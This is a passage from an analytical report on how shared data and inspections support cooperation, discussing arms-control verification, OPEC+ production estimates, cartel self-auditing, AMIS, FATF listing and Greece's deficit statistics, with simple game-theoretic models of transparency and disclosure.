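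The data exchange and inspections thus gave the United States a level of confidence that its intelligence could not provide alone. It is less clear whether they also caused the restraint. Both countries met the limits by the 2018 deadline, but those limits suited their military plans and budgets. Neither country seems to have built far beyond the limits in the first years after the exchanges stopped, so intelligence and public promises were enough to sustain them for a time. But that period was short, and military planners who cannot check a rival's numbers may eventually prepare for the worst.

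### IAEA safeguards: members receive the answer

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, which check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. Each country declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then examine records, take measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement between visits. IAEA staff compare the results with the declaration and draw a conclusion about the country each year.

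Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do not normally see the measurements or camera footage it collects in other countries. The standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency to pass on information it obtains, with limited exceptions. It can give its 35-state governing board the details needed to oversee the agreement, and it can publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if that country consents. The agency's public annual statement mainly groups countries by whether it can conclude that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use or only the material they declared.

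Safeguards under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have included confidentiality from the start. West Germany and Japan had large nuclear industries, and in the 1960s they worried that inspectors would pass commercial secrets to foreign competitors. Some of the information is also dangerous, because sending every member the detailed design of an enrichment plant would help more countries make the material for a bomb. Equal access to raw data works well for the test ban, but it would defeat the purpose of safeguards.

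Members receive more information when a case becomes serious. The agency's reports on Iran, for instance, have given the board figures for the country's stock of enriched uranium. Even then, a government cannot repeat the measurements and has to trust the inspectors' methods and independence. It may have its own intelligence, and some members pass intelligence to the agency. A later section discusses the problems this raises.

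Trade is the clearest form of coordination built on these conclusions. Since 1992 the main nuclear exporters have generally refused to supply reactors or fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states that do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. An exporter can rely on the agency instead of sending its own inspectors, and it knows that its competitors use the same standard. Nobody can show how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without safeguards, because some had allies who promised to defend them and others never wanted a bomb.

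### What each regime made equal

The sharpest contrast is between the test-ban treaty and IAEA safeguards. The test-ban treaty gives all signatories the same evidence but no official verdict on whether anyone has cheated, while the IAEA gives its members a verdict, usually without the evidence. Either arrangement can create common knowledge, but a shared seismogram helps governments act together only if they interpret it the same way, and a shared verdict helps only if they trust the agency that reached it.

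| Regime | Equal access to raw data | Equal ability to analyse it | Equal access to conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban treaty | Yes, for all signatories, but only for data from the shared network | Partly; training and software help, but national expertise varies widely | Shared bulletins describe events; each state judges compliance |
| Open Skies | Yes; any member could obtain the images | No; the sensors were equal but the analysts were not | No joint conclusions |
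| New START, while it worked | Largely, for declarations and inspections, but only between the United States and Russia | Roughly equal between the two | Each side judged the other; a joint commission discussed disputes |
| IAEA safeguards | No; the agency keeps most data confidential | No; members cannot repeat the agency's analysis | Largely; members receive the agency's annual conclusions, and the board receives more detail |

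## Economic regimes that rest on shared figures

Countries and companies also agree to economic limits. Oil exporters agree to limit production, euro-area governments to limit borrowing, and chemical makers have illegally agreed to limit sales. A member gains by secretly exceeding its limit while the others keep to theirs, and it knows its own figures better than anyone else does. Like the parties to an arms treaty, these groups need figures that all their members will accept.

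### Oil quotas and outside estimates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) tries to support the oil price by limiting how much its members produce. Since late 2016 it has set many of these limits with Russia and several other exporters, in a wider group known as OPEC+.

Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) point out in *OPEC Oil Production Data* that an OPEC member may report too much production when it wants a higher quota, and too little when it wants to hide overproduction. Iraq may have done both. While OPEC was negotiating cuts in autumn 2016, Iraq insisted that it was producing about 200,000 barrels a day more than outsiders estimated. It received a quota of 4.351 million barrels a day. From September 2017, its oil ministry reported almost exactly 4.36 million every month, which Mollet and Al Muhanna consider a strong sign of manipulation.

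OPEC judges its members by the average of oil production estimates from several outside organisations, which it calls secondary sources. Its monthly report also gives the members' own figures, as the trade publication Energy Voice notes, so anyone can see the gap between the two.

The secondary sources start with exports, because nearly all the oil leaves by tanker. They add what the country uses at home and adjust for changes in its stocks. If tankers carry away 3 million barrels a day, refineries and power stations use 600,000, and stocks fall by 100,000, the country must be producing 3.5 million.

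Every part of this sum involves guesswork. A tanker's tracking signal does not show how much oil is on board, so analysts assume a standard load, such as 2 million barrels for a very large tanker, and crews sometimes switch the signal off. Saudi Arabia's power stations burn between 300,000 barrels a day and 650,000 at the height of summer, and the exact figure comes out two months late. Analysts estimate some stocks from satellite images of the shadows inside storage tanks with floating lids. They also ask contacts in oil ministries and national oil companies, so the estimates are not fully independent of the governments they are used to judge.

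Nobody can verify the results. In 2016 the sources' estimates of OPEC's total production differed by up to 1.5 million barrels a day, more than the cut of about 1.2 million that OPEC agreed to that November. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. OPEC's figures exclude condensate, a very light oil, and the sources disagreed about whether two large Nigerian fields produced condensate or crude.

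Averaging removes less of the error than it might seem to. Suppose that each of six sources typically misses a country's true production by 100,000 barrels a day. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by 100,000/√6, or about 41,000. But Mollet and Al Muhanna found that many of the sources consult one another before publishing, in "something of an echo chamber". If any two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average typically misses by

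100,000 × √(0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 76,000.

With a hundred such sources it would still miss by about 71,000.

The average is useful despite these errors because no single member controls it and all have accepted it in advance. The members can respond together even when the figure is wrong, as they can when the joint inspection team raises a false alarm.

### Who chooses the sources

The countries choose the secondary sources that judge them. OPEC has changed the list twice since 2018, and each change removed an official agency.

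| | Official agencies | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | International Energy Agency (IEA), US Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Platts, Argus, Energy Intelligence, IHS Markit |
| From March 2022 | EIA | S&P Global (which owns Platts and had bought IHS Markit), Argus, Energy Intelligence, Wood Mackenzie, Rystad |
| From February 2025 | None | S&P Global, Argus, Energy Intelligence, Wood Mackenzie, Kpler, OilX, ESAI |

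The IEA advises mainly oil-importing countries, and in 2021 it described a path to net-zero emissions that needed no new oilfields. People who spoke to S&P Global Commodity Insights, which is also one of OPEC's sources, said OPEC dropped the agency as a source as relations worsened over climate policy and energy supplies. The newsletter MEES reported that the IEA responded by publishing its monthly OPEC+ production figures.

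In February 2025 the OPEC+ monitoring committee dropped the US government's EIA and the consultancy Rystad as data sources, which appears to be the latest change. MEES reported that the decision was unanimous, and OPEC said it followed a thorough analysis by its secretariat. The BOE Report, a Canadian industry site, noted that President Trump had recently called on OPEC to lower prices, but that does not prove a connection.

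Because the members must agree on the sources, no single member can install a friendly one, but together they can remove a source whose views they dislike. The remaining firms still have a commercial reason to be accurate, since they sell data to oil traders who lose money when the numbers are wrong.

OPEC+ has also begun using independent consultants to determine how much each country could produce, which affects its future quota. In November 2026 the group approved assessments of its members' capacity as the basis for 2027 quotas, according to Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026). Some countries were still disputing their figures with the consultants and had until the end of March to finish.

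### What the oil figures have achieved

Agreed estimates have made overproduction visible but have not stopped it. The political scientist Jeff Colgan found in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC's main members together exceeded their quotas almost all the time from 1982 to 2009. In the first half of the 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut production by more than two thirds to support the oil price while other members exceeded their quotas. It then gave up and pumped more, and in 1986 the price more than halved.

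OPEC+ now asks countries that have overproduced to make up for it later by producing less than their quotas. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) lists the cuts that four of them promised. Together, these were to grow from 267,000 barrels a day in December 2025 to 829,000 in June 2026, with Kazakhstan responsible for most of them. In March 2026 Kazakhstan was supposed to produce 1 million barrels a day, more than a third below its quota of 1.569 million.

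By early February the countries had revised these plans, raising the promised cuts for January and lowering those for April and May by more than 100,000 barrels a day each, as Rigzone's *OPEC+ 8 Reaffirm Decision to Pause Output Hikes* (2026) shows. The United Arab Emirates, one of the four, left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. In August the seven remaining countries in the arrangement were still promising to compensate for overproduction since January 2024, according to Rigzone's *OPEC+ 7 Decide to Boost Production Quota* (2026).

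Later production figures are a poor test of compliance. EconoTimes' *OPEC+ Keeps December Oil Production Requirements at September 2026 Levels* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that most Gulf members were producing below their targets in November because the Iran war had disrupted exports. The longer record suggests that an agreed figure lets members argue about repayment instead of who overproduced, but the figure does not give them a way to make Kazakhstan repay.

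### Cartels that audited themselves

Companies that secretly fix prices find it even harder than oil exporters to enforce their agreements. They cannot sue a member that cheats, and outsiders publish no estimates of their sales. In many industrial markets, each supplier also negotiates prices privately with each customer, so rivals cannot see what it charges.

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe two cartels of the early 1990s. One fixed the price of lysine, a feed additive that helps pigs and poultry grow. Its five members agreed on sales quotas, and each reported its sales to Kanji Mimoto, an executive at the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Mimoto compiled a monthly scorecard, which the members received at their quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less.

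The other cartel fixed the price of citric acid, which manufacturers put in soft drinks, food and household cleaners. Every month, members reported their figures to an executive at the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, who telephoned the combined figures back to them. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports. In November 1991 the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from the American company Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so.

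Both systems had weaknesses. Roche saw the other members' reports before adding its own, so it could have adjusted its figure to suit. The Korean company Cheil later said that it had given the other members of the lysine cartel misleading figures. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons, about 5 per cent of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. One internal memo read, "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business." The lysine cartel still largely succeeded, and sales in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan.

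Some cartels hired an outside firm to do this work. Producers of organic peroxides, which plastics and rubber makers use, ran a cartel in Europe from 1971 to 1999. From 1993 the Zurich consultancy AC-Treuhand monitored their detailed sales data, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003). The consultancy also proposed market shares and mediated disputes. Members that strayed from their shares had to pay compensation or give up customers.

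The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) describes how AC-Treuhand recorded the cartel's agreed market shares on pink and red papers that nobody could take out of its offices. It also reimbursed members' travel costs so that their own accounts would not reveal the meetings. This gave the companies close to information parity while hiding the arrangement from their customers and the authorities.

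The Commission fined AC-Treuhand only €1,000, because it had hardly ever penalised a firm in that role. The consultancy was doing similar work for two cartels in heat stabilisers, another kind of plastics additive, and the Commission later fined it €174,000 for each. AC-Treuhand appealed, arguing that it had never sold the products, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). The firm's ordinary services to trade associations included collecting market data and auditing reported figures at members' premises, so it could offer cartels much the same skills.

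Even when good sales data let companies agree on how much each had sold, they could still disagree about what quota each deserved. The peroxides cartel ended after its members failed to agree on new quotas, and its largest member, Akzo, then confessed to the Commission in return for immunity.

### Why a cartel member might report honestly

A cartel member that reports high sales has to pay for them, so it has a reason to underreport them. Harrington and Skrzypacz built a model to explain why members might tell the truth even if nobody could check their reports.

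In the model, a company pays the others an amount z for every unit it reports selling, and they share the money equally. Suppose there are n companies, and one of them wins a sale that would otherwise have gone to a rival. It pays z, and it also loses the z/(n − 1) that it would have received from the rival. The sale therefore costs it

z + z/(n − 1) = nz/(n − 1).

With five companies and a payment of $100 a ton, taking a ton of business from a rival costs a company $125. This removes the temptation to undercut the agreed price, but only if companies report their sales, and a company saves $100 for each ton it hides.

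In the model, the cartel is more likely to collapse into a price war when its members' total reported sales are lower, which discourages them from hiding sales. A company that hides a ton saves money now but risks its future profits. Exaggerating can also be risky, because a total higher than the market could have bought would show that someone was lying.

The threat has a cost, as false alarms do in other models of imperfect monitoring. Demand sometimes falls by itself, and the cartel may then collapse even though everybody has been honest. If this happened too often, the cartel would not be worth preserving. In the simplest version, honest reporting works among sufficiently patient companies if

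μ/(M − μ) > n − 1,

where μ is average demand and M is the highest possible demand. For five companies, the highest possible demand must be less than 25 per cent above the average. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is plausible for many of the commodities in which authorities have found cartels, because companies can predict most changes in demand.

They conclude that self-reports and compensating payments can together sustain a cartel whose members cannot see one another's prices or sales. The model leaves out auditors, who presumably make honesty easier to enforce. But there is little evidence that real cartels planned to collapse when reported sales fell, so the model is better at showing how such a system could work than why these particular companies were mostly honest.

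Two details of the model apply well beyond cartels. The first is that an independent total makes individual reports much easier to check. If everybody knew the total demand, a false report would show up at once because the reports would not add up to it. The second is that a company can use invoices to prove that it made a sale, but it has no document proving that it made no others. Similarly, an inspector who counts a state's declared launchers cannot show by that count that no others are hidden elsewhere.

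These arrangements harmed the people who bought the products. The OECD reported in 2000 that the citric acid cartel had raised prices by up to 30 per cent and overcharged buyers by almost $1.5 billion. When the Commission fined Roche €64 million for its part, the competition commissioner, Mario Monti, said the company had shown disregard for "the customers who paid more", as quoted in Swissinfo's *EU slaps new fine on Roche for price fixing*. Shared, audited figures help a group keep its agreement whether or not it is good for anyone else.

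### Harvest data and export bans

The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) uses shared figures to prevent high prices. In October 2007 India restricted exports of ordinary rice. Vietnam and other exporters followed, and importers such as the Philippines rushed to buy. By spring 2008 the world price had roughly tripled, although there was no serious shortage of rice. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (2012) that governments' efforts to shield their markets caused about 45 per cent of the rise in rice prices from 2006 to 2008, and almost 30 per cent of the rise in wheat prices.

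An export ban keeps food cheap at home but raises prices elsewhere, which gives other exporters a reason to impose bans too. As in the stag hunt, a government that merely expects other bans may act first. Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after a drought, and prices surged again.

The G20's agriculture ministers agreed in June 2011 to create the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS), whose secretariat is at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome. Its members, which include the G20 countries and several other large exporters and importers, share figures on production, trade, consumption and stocks of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. AMIS publishes a report ten times a year, with satellite-based assessments of crops worldwide. It also has a forum where senior officials can confer quickly if a crisis seems to be starting.

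Most of the national figures come from governments, which makes them closer to notifications than to shared verification results. AMIS compensates in part by printing its estimates beside those of the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council. Figures for stocks are the least reliable, because many governments do not know how much grain private traders and farmers hold, and some keep their public reserves secret. China holds around half of the world's stocks of wheat and maize. In 2018 it revised its maize harvests for the previous decade upwards by more than 200 million tonnes in total, so the figures everyone had shared for years were much too low.

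Later food shocks give mixed evidence of whether AMIS helps.

- In 2012 a drought in the United States drove maize to a record price. G20 officials decided that they did not need an emergency meeting, and the main exporters did not repeat the bans of the previous years.
- In 2020 about twenty countries restricted food exports at the start of the pandemic, but many soon lifted the restrictions. Vietnam stopped signing new rice export contracts in March and was exporting normally again by May.
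- In 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed wheat to a record price. India, an AMIS member, banned wheat exports that May, and in July 2023 it banned exports of most ordinary white rice.

Supporters of AMIS can fairly cite 2012 and 2020, though the world had large grain stocks in 2020, so prices might have stayed fairly calm without it. India's bans show a different limit, because its government was worried about prices at home and accurate information about supplies elsewhere could not remove that worry. AMIS probably helps most when governments are about to panic over a shortage that does not exist.

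### A public list that banks enforce

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, sets standards for laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. Most of the world's governments have promised to follow them. A country that does not follow them can attract business from criminals and lenient banks while its neighbours bear the consequences.

Governments check one another through the FATF's mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries study the laws of the country under review, then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials and bank staff. The country comments on their draft report, and representatives of the member states debate it before publication. If the results are poor enough and the country does not improve during an observation period, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. In October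 2022, the FATF added Myanmar to its "black list" of the few countries it considers most dangerous, which already included Iran and North Korea.

The FATF cannot fine anyone, and member governments often have diplomatic reasons not to punish a country for weak banking laws. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that banks and investors do much of the enforcing instead. A bank that deals with a listed country is more likely to handle criminal money and get into trouble with its own regulators, so it asks for more paperwork, charges more or refuses the business. The listed country's own banks and companies then put pressure on their government. Morse finds that listed countries passed the required laws against terrorist financing sooner than similar unlisted countries. Thailand, one of her cases, had been under public FATF monitoring since 2010. In February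 2012 the FATF moved it to a more serious list for making too little progress. Thailand passed new laws early in 2013, and the FATF stopped monitoring it that June.

This partly answers the fear that nobody will act on a shared finding, because each bank can respond to the list in its own interest, without a vote among governments. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because countries often have other problems that also deter investors when they are listed.

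Market pressure works less well on a country that is already cut off from foreign banks. North Korea has spent more than a decade on the FATF black list without changing its conduct. Passing a law is also easier than applying it, and in 2013 the FATF began to rate countries on how well their systems worked in practice, in addition to what their laws required.

### Greece's deficit figures

European Union rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3 per cent of the country's economic output. National statisticians report the deficit to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Until 2010 Eurostat could question these reports and visit the statisticians, but it had no general right to examine the government accounts behind them. All EU governments had the same figures, but those for Greece were wrong.

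| Year | Greek deficit before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8% | 3.4%, in 2004 |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6%, in 2004 |
| 2008 | 5.0% | 7.7%, in October 2009 |
| 2009 | 3.7%, as forecast that April | 12.5%, as forecast that October; 15.4%, in November 2010 |

The 1999 figure had helped Greece join the euro. After the 2004 corrections, the European Commission proposed giving Eurostat the power to audit national accounts, but member governments refused. The audits would have covered their own accounts as well as Greece's.

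Shortly after winning the October 2009 election, a new Greek government announced that the deficit for that year would be much larger than previously reported. The European Commission then found that Greece's statistics had suffered from political interference as well as poor methods. Lenders demanded much higher interest rates from Greece, and by May 2010 it needed a €110 billion rescue. The bad statistics let Greece's debts grow for longer before other governments and lenders reacted, though they did not cause the debts.

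In July 2010 EU governments gave Eurostat most of the powers they had refused it five years earlier. When Eurostat sees serious risks or problems with a country's data, its staff can now examine the accounts of central, regional and local government bodies and the supporting documents. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting deficit or debt data, either deliberately or through serious negligence. The EU fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 after the Valencia region concealed health spending.

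Audits can protect other parties from false figures more easily than they can protect officials who report accurate ones. Andreas Georgiou, who took over Greece's statistical office in 2010, produced deficit figures that Eurostat accepted. Greek prosecutors accused him of exaggerating the deficit and harming the country. Courts cleared him of the most serious charge, but in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending figures to Eurostat without his board's approval.

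### Why security is harder

Mistakes do less harm in these regimes than they do between military rivals, and members can often correct them. If Kazakhstan pumps too much oil in March, it can pump less in June, and Haarmann and Reimer could buy back the citric acid it had oversold. A state that discovers too late that its rival has built a hidden missile force may not get a chance to correct its mistake. OPEC can function with estimates that disagree by 1.5 million barrels a day, but for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, even a few missing warheads would matter.

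Disclosing economic data also carries less military risk than opening military sites. Saudi Arabia can report how much crude its power stations burn without revealing how to destroy them. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter in the years after its true deficit came out, which is far worse than most arms-control violators have suffered, but no enemy could use the corrected accounts to plan an attack. These regimes are therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a common figure, but weak evidence that states will open military sites to produce one.

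## Secrets on both sides: the inspected state's and the accuser's

The fourth premise of the parity argument is that states can tolerate the loss of secrecy that inspections bring. This is true for some weapons, since governments have accepted inspectors at nuclear reactors and missile factories. They have not accepted them aboard their satellites.

The accuser also has secrets to protect. A government that catches a rival cheating may withhold its evidence because the evidence could reveal how the government obtained it. An agreement can protect the inspected state's secrets by limiting what inspectors see and pass on. Protecting the accuser's secrets means letting inspectors receive evidence in confidence, but the accused state may then be unable to examine it.

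### How much openness is enough, and how much is too much

Arms control could save rivals a great deal of money, yet they rarely agree to it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because the monitoring side may see too much. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. A workable deal has to give the monitoring state a good enough chance of catching a cheat, which they call the transparency requirement. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

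In their model, state A monitors state B, and A can reward B's restraint with a better settlement of their disputes. To use invented numbers, suppose that A and B share something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a disputed oilfield. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent peace is worth 10 to them together. Without a deal, A expects B to arm, so A immediately starts an arms race that leaves A with 5 and B with 3 and wastes the other 2. A deal would save that 2, and A could offer B all of it, so B could get as much as 5 by complying.

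B can instead try to build a secret missile force. This costs 0.1 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Success is worth 8 to B, because A would then have to make large concessions. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability p and ends the deal. Leaving aside this year's share, which B gets either way, cheating for a year is worth

−0.1 + 0.9 × [0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × (3p + 5(1 − p))] = 4.94 − 1.44p.

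Complying is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so B complies if p is at least 0.31. If A's satellites alone provide a p of only 0.2, B has to admit inspectors.

Now suppose that what the inspectors learn improves A's position in an arms race or war by g and worsens B's by the same amount. A could get 5 + g by breaking the deal, so it will not accept less, which leaves at most 5 − g to reward B. Because the reward is smaller, B needs closer watching, and p has to be at least 0.31 + 0.125g.

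The deal must also be worth at least as much as the two states could get by breaking it openly. A could start an arms race next year using the inspectors' information, which is worth 0.9 × (5 + g) today. B could expel the inspectors and start building, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3) = 3.5. Adding the 1 that they have already shared this year gives

1 + 0.9(5 + g) + 3.5 ≤ 10, which means g ≤ 1.11.

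The more B opens up, the larger g becomes. The table shows what happens at different rates of leakage.

| What A gains for each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest detection rate that deters B | Highest rate at which A still keeps the deal | Rates that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | No limit | 31% or more |
| 0.2 | 34% | 76% | 34% to 76% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 39% | None |

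In the last row, any inspection thorough enough to deter B from cheating also reveals information that A would be tempted to use against B. B knows this and refuses to let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections leaked nothing, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was. The underlying obstacle in their model is that A cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

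### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect his life and rule, since the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

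Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also show how he was guarded. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, was also responsible for his personal safety. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials saw the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

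Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence for Iraq's motive, but the claim about the war is more speculative, because the US Congress had made supporting Saddam's removal American policy in 1998, and a clean inspection report might not have satisfied Washington.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War and believed the inspections had worked.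 France wanted similar inspections in any wider agreement.

Britain refused inspections because it had too few weapons. Its stocks of some war materials had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown France how little that promise was worth. So openness can damage a state's alliances as well as help its enemies.

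The INF Treaty shows how changing the inspection terms can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial methods.

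The United States later proposed inspections at a single missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides knew that the narrower inspections could miss some violations. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

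This is probably the best of the three cases for the theory, because the same two rivals were negotiating over the same kind of missile. But the Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and might have accepted risks that his predecessors would not. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off can explain only part of that spending.

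### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The trade-off is more severe when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look the same as a commercial one, so inspectors would have to examine it more closely. The trade-off is also more severe when armed forces and businesses use the technology widely. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who examines its satellites may learn how its forces communicate, navigate and find targets.

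| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements, some with inspections | Warships, aircraft and tanks: some agreements, which rely on national intelligence or restrict what inspectors can see |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear material and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

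The history of about two dozen modern weapons technologies broadly fits this pattern. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which limits a technology in the most difficult group but has no system for verifying compliance. The evidence for the easiest group is thin, because only long-range missiles and early space technology have belonged to it. Politics also matters, since states sometimes have no interest in limiting a weapon they could easily monitor.

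Technologies can also move between groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, partly because the Soviets would not accept inspections. At the time, Soviet missiles and satellite launchers used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1972 missile talks to better spy satellites, but the missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets.

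Space technology became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that could approach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans said the shuttle was not a weapon but could not find an acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections good enough to verify a ban might reveal too much about American satellites, and the two countries never agreed on a ban.

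States accepted nuclear inspections more readily because the technology has few uses outside weapons and energy. Even West German officials, who worried about their commercial secrets, saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that their country was not building a bomb.

Artificial intelligence seems to belong in the most difficult group, since military and civilian software can look alike and both have many uses. Monitoring chips and data centres, as some have proposed, would avoid inspecting the software itself, but it would still have to be designed to limit what else it revealed.

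### When the accuser has something to hide

Suppose an engineer in B's missile programme tells A about thirty launchers hidden in a forest. If A publishes the engineer's sketch of the site, B may work out who drew it. A state faces a disclosure dilemma when it has evidence of a violation but would expose its sources and methods by showing it.

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that this often stops governments from revealing violations they would like to expose. Their solution is an international organisation that can analyse secret evidence and act on it without letting it spread. Suppose that exposing the launchers is worth 5 to A, and that the engineer's future reports are worth 6. If publication is certain to cost A its source, A keeps quiet. A could instead tip off inspectors who have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the story and a probability q of leaking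 it. The tip is then worth

0.8 × 5 − 6q,

which is positive if q is below two thirds. With a 10 per cent chance of a leak, it is worth 3.4.

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on the intelligence that governments had given to the IAEA and examined every case of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The first finding supports the theory more directly, because the number of suspected facilities could also have fallen because the IAEA gained broader inspection powers in the 1990s or some states became better at hiding them.

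These findings suggest that more openness does not always improve verification. The IAEA would probably receive fewer tips if it had to show every one to all its members. Acton wants intelligence sharing to become more common, and notes that it seems to have increased during the agency's investigation of Iran.

Secrecy has drawbacks, as Carnegie and Carson acknowledge. It conflicts with the goal of international transparency and gives well-informed states subtle influence. A government with good satellites and many spies can affect which countries the inspectors investigate, and other members may never learn why. All parties may then receive the same conclusion but know very different amounts about how the investigation began.

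### When publicity encourages more cheating

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing a violation can be harmful even if it puts no source at risk. A state that learns its rival is building a nuclear weapon may want one too, which they call the threat mechanism. States the weapon does not threaten may still conclude that the rules are weaker than they had thought and that breaking them would do little damage to their reputation. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism and base it partly on research into subjects such as tax evasion, where people who discover that cheating is common may become more willing to cheat.

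In their model, an enforcer knows that one state has broken the rules, but a second state does not know this. The enforcer's best choice depends on how each of the two states would react if the violation were made public.

| | The violator would stop | The violator would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| **The other state would keep to the rules** | Publicise | Publicise |
| **The other state would probably break them too** | Publicise | Hide the violation |

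Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with American policy towards 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes that existed after the late 1960s. They used declassified documents to find out what American officials expected and whether they tried to hide each programme. The United States hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In all five cases, officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other countries would follow.

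By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make Israel give it up. That summer he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that other countries would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme secret.

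South Korea was different because it depended on American trade, loans and military protection. When the United States discovered South Korea's weapons programme in 1975, American officials warned potential suppliers of nuclear equipment, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. Although the United States did not expect Brazil to stop its programme, it made that programme known too, because only Argentina seemed at all likely to respond by building a bomb.

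Carnegie and Carson argue that the United States was not simply protecting its friends when it hid other states' programmes. Iraq and India, whose programmes it hid, were not American allies, and the eight publicised cases in their study include South Korea and Taiwan, both close partners. They also reject the idea that Washington hid the programmes it could not stop to avoid looking weak, since it publicised those of Argentina and Brazil. They accept that other causes were enough to explain American policy towards Pakistan.

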